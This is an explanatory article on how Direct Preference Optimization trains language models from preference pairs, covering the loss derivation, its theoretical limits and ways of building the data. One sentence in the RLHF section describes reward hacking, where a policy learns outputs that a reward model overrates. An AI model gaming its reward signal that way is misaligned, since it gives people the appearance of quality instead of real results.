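# How Direct Preference Optimization Updates a Language Model

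## Language models, probabilities and learning from preferences

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. Each training step computes the probability the model assigns to each response, compares these probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the model, and changes the model's weights so that the better response becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, then the standard way to train a model on people's judgements.

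### From a prompt to a probability

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports a text vocabulary of 131,072 entries for its family of open Swiss models, so each prediction by these models is a list of 131,072 probabilities.

The model first computes a number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

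p(token i) = e^(logit of i) ÷ (sum of e^(logit of j) over every token j)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always sum to 1, so a token can gain probability only if other tokens lose it. This constraint helps explain some of DPO's odder failures.

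To write a response, a program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the token picked is a marker that ends the response. Scoring a response that already exists needs no random picking. The program feeds in the prompt and the response together and reads off, at each position, the probability of the token that actually comes next. The probability of the whole response is the product of those numbers, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

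p(response) = p(token 1 given the prompt) × p(token 2 given the prompt and token 1) × …

For example, the prompt might be "What is the capital of France?" and the response might have three tokens: the word "Paris", a full stop and the end marker. The sum below uses invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability, given everything before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.6 | −0.511 |
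| full stop | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| end marker | 0.9 | −0.105 |
| whole response | 0.27 (product) | −1.309 (sum) |

The last figure, −1.309, is the log-probability of the response. Practitioners prefer it to the probability, 0.27, partly because multiplying many small numbers soon gives a result too small for a computer to represent. If a response has 500 tokens with probability 0.5 each, its probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, which is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but its log-probability is about −347. Logarithms also turn ratios into differences, which DPO uses throughout. If training doubles the probability of the Paris response from 0.27 to 0.54, its log-probability rises by 0.69, and doubling from 0.0027 to 0.0054 adds the same amount.

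A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which can be positive because no probability exceeds 1. A long response, however good, therefore usually has a much lower log-probability than a short one.

For each prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over all the responses it could give. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy, and papers on DPO use the same word for the model being trained.

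### Learning from examples

Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the logits, to reduce a loss. The loss is a single number, computed from the model's outputs on some examples, that falls as the outputs get closer to the target. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with fresh examples.

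If a model has one weight, w, and its loss is (w − 3)², then at w = 1 the loss is 4 and the gradient is −4. With a learning rate (the multiplier that sets the size of the step) of 0.1, the new weight is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and the loss drops to 2.56. A language model has billions of weights, and the probability of every response depends on the same ones, so a step meant to change the probability of one response will change those of many others too.

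Most of a model's training is next-token prediction on a vast body of text. Lambert (2026), a researcher who helped build the open Olmo models, says in the talk *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that this text usually amounts to between 5 and 50 trillion tokens or more. This first phase produces a model that continues text. Lambert's example is the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open model, answered George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a version with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

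Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step from one behaviour to the other. People or stronger models supply good responses to a set of prompts, and gradient descent makes those responses more probable. The loss on each response is minus its log-probability. For the Paris response above, the loss is 1.309. It would be 0.69 if the response had a probability of one half, and 0 if it were certain.

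SFT works well, but it trains the model only on responses to copy. Its loss doesn't distinguish a nearly correct answer from a terrible one, since neither appears in the data. Imitation also reproduces whatever is in the examples, including mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model that faithfully copied what people write might assert the misconception in half of its answers about it, whereas a useful model should have information about the misconception without asserting it that often.

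### Learning from comparisons

Choosing the better of two responses takes much less skill and time than writing an ideal one, which for many requests nobody could define. Lambert's talk gives the example of a backflip. It is hard to write down a formula for a good one, but most people who watch two can pick the better. The talk also compares two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One mentions the Apollo program, a descent to the lunar surface and the collection of samples, while the other says that people built a special rocket, walked around and came home safely. A parent can choose between them without a theory of how to write for children. Rafailov and colleagues also note that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

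A comparison shows only which response is preferred, but training needs numbers. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), connects the two by mapping any number to a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 at z = 0, 0.73 at z = 1 and 0.88 at z = 2. It is symmetrical in that σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so σ(−2) is 0.12.

The Bradley-Terry model applies this to preferences. It assumes that each response has a score, r, and that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

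p(A preferred to B) = e^(r of A) ÷ (e^(r of A) + e^(r of B)) = σ(r of A − r of B)

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, people should choose A 88% of the time. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same 88%, because only the difference between the scores affects the percentage. The derivation of DPO depends on this.

The model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also cannot represent groups with different tastes. If half of the annotators firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, the best-fitting scores are equal, just as they would be if everyone were indifferent. If one group is larger, the response it prefers gets the higher score. Liu and colleagues list this among the known weaknesses of ordinary DPO, which assumes uniform preferences among annotators and so often skews the language model towards the majority.

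### The route through a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the established way to learn from comparisons, and DPO starts from the same goal. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT made the three-step version of RLHF standard. Lambert estimates that it used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, 100,000 comparisons and 100,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developers then sample pairs of responses from the SFT model, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model on the answers. (Despite the method's name, much of the feedback now comes from other AI models.) The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer on top that outputs one number, the Bradley-Terry score. Its loss for a pair is −ln σ(score of the preferred response − score of the other).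 The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so gradient descent mostly corrects pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

The last step trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. The reward model was trained on responses typical of the SFT model, so its scores become unreliable on text that looks very different. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates, a failure known as reward hacking, or to give the same high-scoring answer repeatedly.

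The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. Imagine a prompt with only two possible responses. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy has moved to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

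It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the two models in this example changes the value to 0.51, so it lacks the symmetry of a true distance, though people often call it one.

RLHF then maximises the following quantity:

average reward of the policy's responses − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The positive number β (beta) sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference model. If the responses above had an average reward of 2.0 and β were 0.5, the penalty would be 0.18 and the total would be 2.0 − 0.18 = 1.82. A further change to the policy improves the total only if it raises the average reward by more than it raises the penalty.

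Gradients cannot pass directly from the reward to the model's weights, because each sampled token is a discrete choice. Reinforcement learning instead samples responses, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score better than expected. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits the size of each update and uses another network, the critic, to estimate the expected score.

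RLHF therefore requires a lot of computing resources. A standard set-up uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. The policy must also generate new responses throughout training, one token at a time. Liu and colleagues add that the reinforcement learning is often unstable. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of an online course that in the spring of 2023 many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open at all, and that most models described as "aligned" had been through only SFT.

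Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023. It keeps the Bradley-Terry model and the goal of high reward with little drift, but it combines reward-model fitting and reinforcement learning into a single loss on the preference pairs. The policy's probabilities, relative to those of the reference model, replace the reward model's scores. Training in this basic form needs no critic and generates no responses. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

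Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that DPO took a few months to become widely used because people first had to find suitable data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β, released in October 2023, was the first of many popular models to use DPO. Lambert's rule of thumb, an experienced practitioner's estimate, is that DPO reaches about 80% or more of the final performance for far less work.

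In 2026 DPO is mostly one of several training stages. Xu and colleagues apply it to Apertus 1.5 after SFT and reinforcement learning, and *Ministral 3* (2026) describes it as the last stage for a family of small models from the French company Mistral. Both teams use an online variant that generates fresh responses during training. According to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a June 2026 podcast, the leading published recipes have largely replaced DPO with large-scale reinforcement learning and distillation (training one model on the outputs of others). Lambert, the podcast's host, still expects DPO to help teams that are trying to get a simpler recipe working. OpenAI also sold DPO as a way for customers to adapt its models, but its *Direct preference optimization* guide now carries a notice that the fine-tuning service is closing and that eligible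 existing customers can start training jobs only through January 6, 2027.

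## Deriving the loss from the goal of higher reward

DPO and RLHF both aim to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues solve for the best policy with algebra, then rearrange the solution into a loss that needs only preference pairs, so DPO doesn't have to sample responses and score them.

### The best policy for a known reward

Fix one prompt, x, and suppose for now that every possible response y has a known reward, r(y). Let π(y) be the policy's probability for y and ref(y) the reference model's. The reward and the KL penalty are both averaged over the policy's own responses, so they fit under one average:

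objective = average of [ r(y) − β × ln(π(y) ÷ ref(y)) ]

Taking −β outside the brackets turns the problem round, so that the best policy is now the one that makes the average as small as possible:

objective = −β × average of [ ln(π(y) ÷ ref(y)) − r(y) ÷ β ]

Since r(y) ÷ β is the natural logarithm of e^(r(y) ÷ β), the two terms merge into a single logarithm:

objective = −β × average of ln( π(y) ÷ [ref(y) × e^(r(y) ÷ β)] )

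This is nearly a KL divergence, but a KL divergence compares two probability distributions, and the numbers ref(y) × e^(r(y) ÷ β) do not sum to 1. Dividing each by their total, called the partition function Z(x), makes them a proper distribution:

Z(x) = sum of ref(y) × e^(r(y) ÷ β) over every possible response y

best(y) = ref(y) × e^(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

The objective then becomes

objective = β × ln Z(x) − β × (KL divergence of π from best)

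The first term does not depend on the policy, so training cannot change it. The KL divergence is never negative (Gibbs' inequality), so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero. The policy then equals best(y), the reference model reweighted by e^(reward ÷ β). This result was known before DPO.

Suppose a child asks why it rains and the model can give only three answers: a clear one, a dry one and a wrong one. Let β be 0.5.

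| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | e^(reward ÷ β) | Reference × e^(reward ÷ β) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 0.20 | 1.0 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.47 |
| dry | 0.50 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 0.43 |
| wrong | 0.30 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| total | 1.00 | | | Z = 3.14 | 1.00 |

The clear answer's probability more than doubles, but the dry one stays close behind because it was more likely under the reference model. The best policy has an average reward of 0.69 and a penalty of 0.12, for a total of 0.57. The reference model's total is 0.45. A policy that always gave the clear answer would have an average reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.80, for a total of 0.20. With β at 0.1, the penalty for drifting from the reference model is smaller, and the best policy gives the clear answer 98% of the time.

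Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly for a real model, because it is a sum over all responses of every length. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, there are about 1.5 × 10⁵¹ possible sequences of ten tokens. Even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation, so the formula for the best policy is of little direct use.

### Turning the policy back into a reward

The same formula is more useful in the other direction. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward gives

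r(y) = β × ln(best(y) ÷ ref(y)) + β × ln Z(x)

In the example, the first term for the clear answer is 0.5 × ln(0.47 ÷ 0.20) = 0.43 and the second is 0.5 × ln 3.14 = 0.57. They add up to the original reward of 1. The second term still contains the troublesome Z(x), but Z(x) is the same for every response to the prompt.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Substituting the formula for each reward gives

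p(chosen preferred) = σ( [β × ln(best(chosen) ÷ ref(chosen)) + β × ln Z(x)] − [β × ln(best(rejected) ÷ ref(rejected)) + β × ln Z(x)] )

Both brackets contain β × ln Z(x), so it cancels. This requires both responses to answer the same prompt, because with different prompts their β × ln Z terms could differ. In the example, the clear answer's first term is 0.43 and the dry answer's is −0.07. The difference is 0.5, which equals the gap between their rewards, so people should prefer the clear answer 62% of the time.

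This equation links preferences to the best policy, which is still unknown. The last step puts the trainable policy π in its place and adjusts the weights until the formula gives the recorded preferences as high a probability as possible. For one pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

loss = −ln σ( β × ln(π(chosen) ÷ ref(chosen)) − β × ln(π(rejected) ÷ ref(rejected)) )

The DPO loss is the ordinary reward-model loss with log-ratios in place of the reward model's scores. Rafailov and colleagues show that the same cancellation works when annotators rank several responses instead of choosing between two.

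### The implicit reward

The quantity β × ln(π(y) ÷ ref(y)) is the implicit reward of a response. It is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable. Lambert stresses that DPO therefore learns a reward model, which people often miss because the method appears to train only a policy.

Theorem 1 of the DPO paper shows that this form does not restrict the rewards DPO can learn, except for a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if, for each prompt, they differ by the same amount on every response. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because this difference cancels in every comparison. They also have the same best policy, because adding the same amount to every reward multiplies every e^(reward ÷ β) by a common factor, which dividing by Z(x)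 removes. The theorem states that every set of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β × ln(π(y) ÷ ref(y)). A further proof shows that each set contains only one such reward, the one for which Z(x) is exactly 1. For the three answers about rain, its values are 0.43, −0.07 and −0.57, which are the original rewards minus 0.57.

The theorem requires the reference model to give every response nonzero probability, which a softmax guarantees. It allows π to be any distribution. One practical consequence is that implicit rewards are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. If a response to one prompt has an implicit reward of 2 and a response to another prompt has an implicit reward of 1, the first response is not necessarily better.

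### When no single score fits the preferences

The derivation shows that DPO is equivalent to reward maximisation under four conditions, none of which holds exactly in practice. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy must be able to represent the best distribution, the data must compare enough of the relevant responses, and training must reach the minimum of the loss.

The clearest case of preferences that scores cannot reproduce is a cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Matching each win rate requires a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the three differences would have to total 2.08, but score differences around any loop must total zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score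 and predicts that each wins half the time.

Preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry model even when they aren't cyclic. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model requires them to choose A over C 88% of the time. If they actually choose A over C 73% of the time, no set of scores fits all three figures. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this misfit by summing the log-odds around triples of responses and averaging the squared sums. They prove that a larger network can remove errors due to limited capacity but not this misfit.

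*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that in such cases the fit recovers the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the real preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared in the data. The paper also describes a case where the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, in which one generator supplies the chosen responses and another independently supplies the rejected ones. The recovered score is then the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the first generator to its probability under the second, which need not match what any person values.

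When people disagree about three or more responses, the one that a majority likes best may not get the highest score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people: two rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. If each person compares every pair, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so a Bradley-Terry fit puts red first although three of the five people like blue best. Ranking responses by their number of wins is called the Borda rule. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that, with unlimited data, DPO's implicit rewards rank responses in the same order as their Borda counts.

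That order can also differ from the order of average reward. In one example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones 1, yet medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either, so DPO favours them. The ranking also depends on how often the developers sampled each response. In another example, raising a third response's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data.

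Much of this criticism applies equally to RLHF, which fits the same model to the same comparisons. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) treat the two methods as equivalent and study how far average user satisfaction can fall below the best achievable level. Every method loses some satisfaction in the worst case. In one setting, where each person supplies a single comparison and choices follow tastes fairly closely, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best level. When drift from the reference model is limited, the worst case is far worse for RLHF and DPO than for Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in direct comparisons. These worst cases are taken over all imaginable populations, so they don't show how much real users lose.

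Xiao and colleagues (2025), whom Dong and colleagues cite, offer another defence by proving that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so its predicted percentages can be wrong. This argument helps less with DPO because the size of a reward difference also determines how far the probabilities should move. Wills and colleagues offer a guarantee that holds despite misfit. They measure the share of comparisons in which the policy, compared with the reference model, raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other's. If the loss is within 0.02 of its lowest possible value, that share is within 20 percentage points of the best possible. They add that this does not prove the model's own responses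 have improved.

### When the policy cannot represent the optimum

A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so it cannot set each probability independently. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the closest reward that the policy can express, where closeness depends on which pairs are common in the data.

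Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one weight, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, with equal probabilities and an average reward of 2. Raising A's probability lowers B's. Suppose nearly all the pairs compare A with C. People usually prefer A, so DPO raises θ. With β = 10, θ settles near 0.1, where A has a probability of 0.37, C has 0.33 and B, the best response, has only 0.30. The average reward falls to 1.97. If most pairs had compared A with B instead, DPO would have lowered θ and the average reward would have risen.

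The drop is small, but it occurs even with unlimited data, perfect Bradley-Terry preferences and exact minimisation. RLHF with an accurate reward model would not lower the average reward, because it evaluates the policy's own responses. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds adjustable terms to the loss to account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25% to 27% with DPO and to 39% with AuxDPO. The gain is large, but it does not prove that this fault caused DPO's lower accuracy.

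RLHF has a corresponding weakness, since its reward model may be unable to represent the true reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out which method does better in each case, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Both reach the optimum | DPO does at least as well |
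| Policy cannot express the optimum | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win; they tie if both can express the same rewards |

They checked the pattern on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million weights, using an online form of DPO. RLHF did better than DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, but DPO did better when they weakened the reward model instead. They suggest that DPO beat PPO in the original 2023 experiments partly because the reward model there was weak.

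They also give a reason to expect the policy to be the weaker part. While a reward model scores a finished response, a policy has to build the same information into every token's probability, which means accounting for how the reference model would probably continue from that point. This function is harder to represent and to learn from limited data. In a task they constructed, where only a few of many features affect the reward, a reward model could exploit that simplicity and needed far fewer comparisons than DPO.

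### Missing comparisons

The loss contains only the responses in the dataset. If no pair includes a certain kind of response, the loss does not directly determine its implicit reward, and its probability changes only because training on other responses changes the weights they share. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the number of pairs needed by any method that uses a fixed dataset, including DPO, depends on how well the data cover the responses that the best policy would favour.

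The comparisons must also connect different kinds of answers. If every pair compares two formal answers or two casual ones, the data cannot show whether formal answers are better than casual ones. According to Pukdee and colleagues, this connectivity and the size of the reward differences determine how quickly the scores become accurate. Gopalan and colleagues' example shows that coverage is not enough by itself, since the reference model there gives each of the three responses a probability of one third.

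### The minimum and the first few steps

Even at the minimum of the loss, the model may give the rejected response more probability than the chosen one. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by 100 to 1, the chosen response has a reward 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. The best policy improves the chosen response's odds by a factor of e², about 7.4, so the rejected response is still favoured by more than 13 to 1. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that such cases break the equivalence between the two methods. The algebra above doesn't support that, because it doesn't depend on the best policy ranking the chosen response first. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF's optimum can also favour the rejected response. Their example is better read as an objection to the goal the two methods share, because that goal ties the result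 to a reference model that may be badly wrong. They propose adding a constraint that requires the chosen response to be more probable than the rejected one.

A DPO run takes a limited number of small gradient steps and stops, so Lambert's description of DPO as stepping exactly to the solution set by β is true only of the ideal minimum. If the same response is always preferred in the data, there is no finite minimum to reach. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, every implicit reward is zero, and the predicted preference for every pair is 50%. Suppose training on the rain question stops when the clear, dry and wrong answers have probabilities of 0.30, 0.48 and 0.22. The implicit rewards of the clear and dry answers then differ by 0.22, less than half the true gap of 0.5. Like every policy, this one is optimal for some reward, but it is not yet optimal for the reward that produced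 the preferences.

Until training converges, the model's distance from the reference model depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as β, and the loss never measures the KL divergence over the model's own responses. Shi and colleagues note that DPO and RLHF can take different paths at different speeds even when they share an optimum, so stopping both early may produce different models.

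## Preparing the preference pairs and the starting model

The training data for DPO is a list of records, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. An invented record might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Can I freeze cooked rice? |
| Chosen | Yes. Cool it within an hour, freeze it in small portions, and reheat it until it is steaming hot. |
| Rejected | Yes, cooked rice freezes very well and lots of people do it. |

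The prompt can also include an earlier conversation, with the two responses as alternative next replies.

The label records only which response is better. The annotator may have chosen the response for its safety advice, but it is also longer and more direct, and the label would be the same if either of those had been the reason. If annotators choose the longer response throughout a dataset, the model can lower its loss by learning to write at length, whatever the annotators' reasons were.

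The record also omits the strength of the preference. An annotator who thinks the rejected answer could make someone ill produces the same record as one who can barely choose. Lambert notes that DPO therefore treats every pair as equally important. The data can reflect strength only if the same comparison is recorded more than once. If ten people compare the same two responses and seven prefer the first, keeping all ten records preserves the 70% split, but a single record would be the same if all ten had agreed.

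### Who chooses the better response

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and in most popular datasets an AI judge now compares the responses. For the open Tülu 3 models, for example, the developers used a pool of models to generate responses to 271,000 prompts and had GPT-4o score them. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and a lower-scoring response became the rejected one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scoring cost about $10,000.

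AI judges have their own biases. Lambert mentions that GPT-4 is known to favor long answers and text that resembles its own. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65% of the time, though people also often disagree with one another.

For mathematics and code, a program can check the answers, so correct solutions can be labelled as preferred over incorrect ones. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much this rule contributes. They collected one model's solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems and trained Nemotron-8B on each possible arrangement of correct and incorrect solutions as the chosen and rejected responses. Accuracy on mathematics rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when correct solutions were chosen over incorrect ones, and to at least 71.9% with every other arrangement, including incorrect solutions chosen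 over correct ones.

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But if an ordering and its reverse both help, some of the gain may come from the training itself and have little to do with which solution is better.

The easiest way to label the pairs is to assume, without judging them, that a larger model's response is better than a smaller one's. Geng and colleagues found that this assumption matched GPT-4o's judgments on 80.5% of the pairs in their best dataset.

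### Where the responses come from

Responses are on-policy if the model being trained wrote them and off-policy if people or other models did. The argument for on-policy pairs is that they compare responses the model is already likely to write. The DPO loss compares the probabilities of the particular responses in a pair. If the model would almost never write either one, changing their relative probability may have little effect on the text it does write, and lowering the probability of very unlikely text can even do harm.

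*OffSeeker* (2026), a paper on an AI agent for long research tasks, describes one way to build such pairs. The developers had the SFT model attempt each task several times and scored the attempts. They paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, making four pairs per task, and kept only the pairs in which the chosen attempt scored higher. This left about 21,000 pairs.

Several experiments favour on-policy data. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that adding responses from the SFT model to the pool improved average results over a dataset written entirely by other models. *3D-Properties* (2024) compared four combinations of on-policy and off-policy responses and found that training was most stable, and results were best, when both responses in a pair were on-policy. *CroCo* (2026), which covers several languages, trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs generated by another model, aya-3B. Scores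 never rose by more than 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly, whereas pairs from the model's own responses helped in 10 of 14 settings.

Pairs written by a much stronger outside model can work better than on-policy pairs. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that, for training Mistral-Base, pairs written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct worked better than pairs written by Mistral-Base itself. On-policy pairs still worked better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which were already instruction-trained. A weak model's own best responses may not be good enough for it to learn much from.

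Preference datasets often mix on-policy and off-policy responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, added on-policy rejected responses to an off-policy dataset and measured the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with another model's. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Increasing the on-policy share to 20% did not raise the win rate further.

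Even on-policy pairs become outdated during training, because they were sampled from an earlier version of the model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* gives a theoretical reason why fresh samples can help. With large enough batches, each update produces a policy whose own responses cover the good ones better, which makes the next update's error smaller. Online variants of DPO use this effect, but they require generating and labelling responses throughout training.

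### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues propose that the difference in quality between the two responses, the delta, can matter more than how good either one is. If so, a model could improve by learning from pairs in which both responses are worse than its own.

Their simplest experiment replaced quality with something countable, the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 per response on average.

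| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT made the model's outputs more like the examples. DPO made the model exaggerate the difference between the preferred and rejected responses, far beyond the examples themselves, until it formatted nearly every word as a heading.

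A formula from Pan and colleagues helps explain the overshoot. If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from two sources, the policy that minimises the DPO loss gives each response a probability proportional to

reference probability × (probability under the chosen source ÷ probability under the rejected source)^(1/β)

Suppose the chosen source uses a heading in 20% of its responses and the rejected source in 10%, and they differ in no other way. The odds of a heading are then 0.25 and 0.11, a ratio of 2.25. With β = 0.1, the exponent 1/β is 10, and 2.25¹⁰ is about 3,300. A model that began with headings in 10% of its responses would end with them in 99.7% at the minimum of the loss. Real training stops well short of that minimum, but a small difference between the sources can still change the model a lot.

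For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues took the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and kept the prompts from its original preference data. Without using a judge, they had a small model write every chosen response and an even smaller model write every rejected one. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
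| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

Training on the best of these pairings matched training on data that had required 70-billion-parameter models and GPT-4o's scores. Qwen 2.5 3B itself averages 57.5 on the same benchmarks, barely above the SFT model, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B averages only 45.8. When the researchers had GPT-4o relabel the best dataset, the result was 62.9, so relabeling did not improve the average. The recipe also worked on OLMo 2 7B, scoring 55.0 compared with 54.8 for the original data.

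They then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, with GPT-4o scoring samples of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between the paired models' average scores widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the trained model worse. Both models in each of these pairs were much stronger than the model being trained, and Geng and colleagues suspect that training made good behaviour less likely along with the rejected responses.

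They also prove a version of the hypothesis for linear classifiers, which are much simpler models. Each teacher is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and a better teacher points closer to the true direction. Subtracting the worse teacher from the better one leaves a direction that points partly in the true direction, even if both teachers are poor. The difference still contains the teachers' mistakes, but in a high-dimensional space these rarely line up with the student's own, so a moderate amount of training usually helps.

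Developers soon adopted the idea. Lambert reports that the teams behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, both released in 2025, independently decided to use Qwen3 32B for the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B for the rejected ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls its measures to widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses critical to the quality of the pairs. Because larger models write longer responses, the Olmo 3 team also limited the difference in length within each pair to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn parts of the data.

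### What the 2026 tests found

Lee and colleagues extended the idea to reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B on pairs in which the chosen solution came from a 7-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 3-billion-parameter model. This improved Nemotron-8B about as much as training on pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, with answers checked by a program. SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made Nemotron-8B worse. Taking the chosen solutions from stronger models barely changed the results in mathematics, the subject of the training data, but steadily improved them in science and coding.

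Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, got a much less favourable result. They trained the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B on its original preference data, built with many models and an AI judge, and separately on the same prompts with responses from one larger and one smaller model. The original data raised the average of four benchmarks by 4.80 points. The single pairings lowered it by 0.14 on average across several choices of models. Six other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, also did better with the original data.

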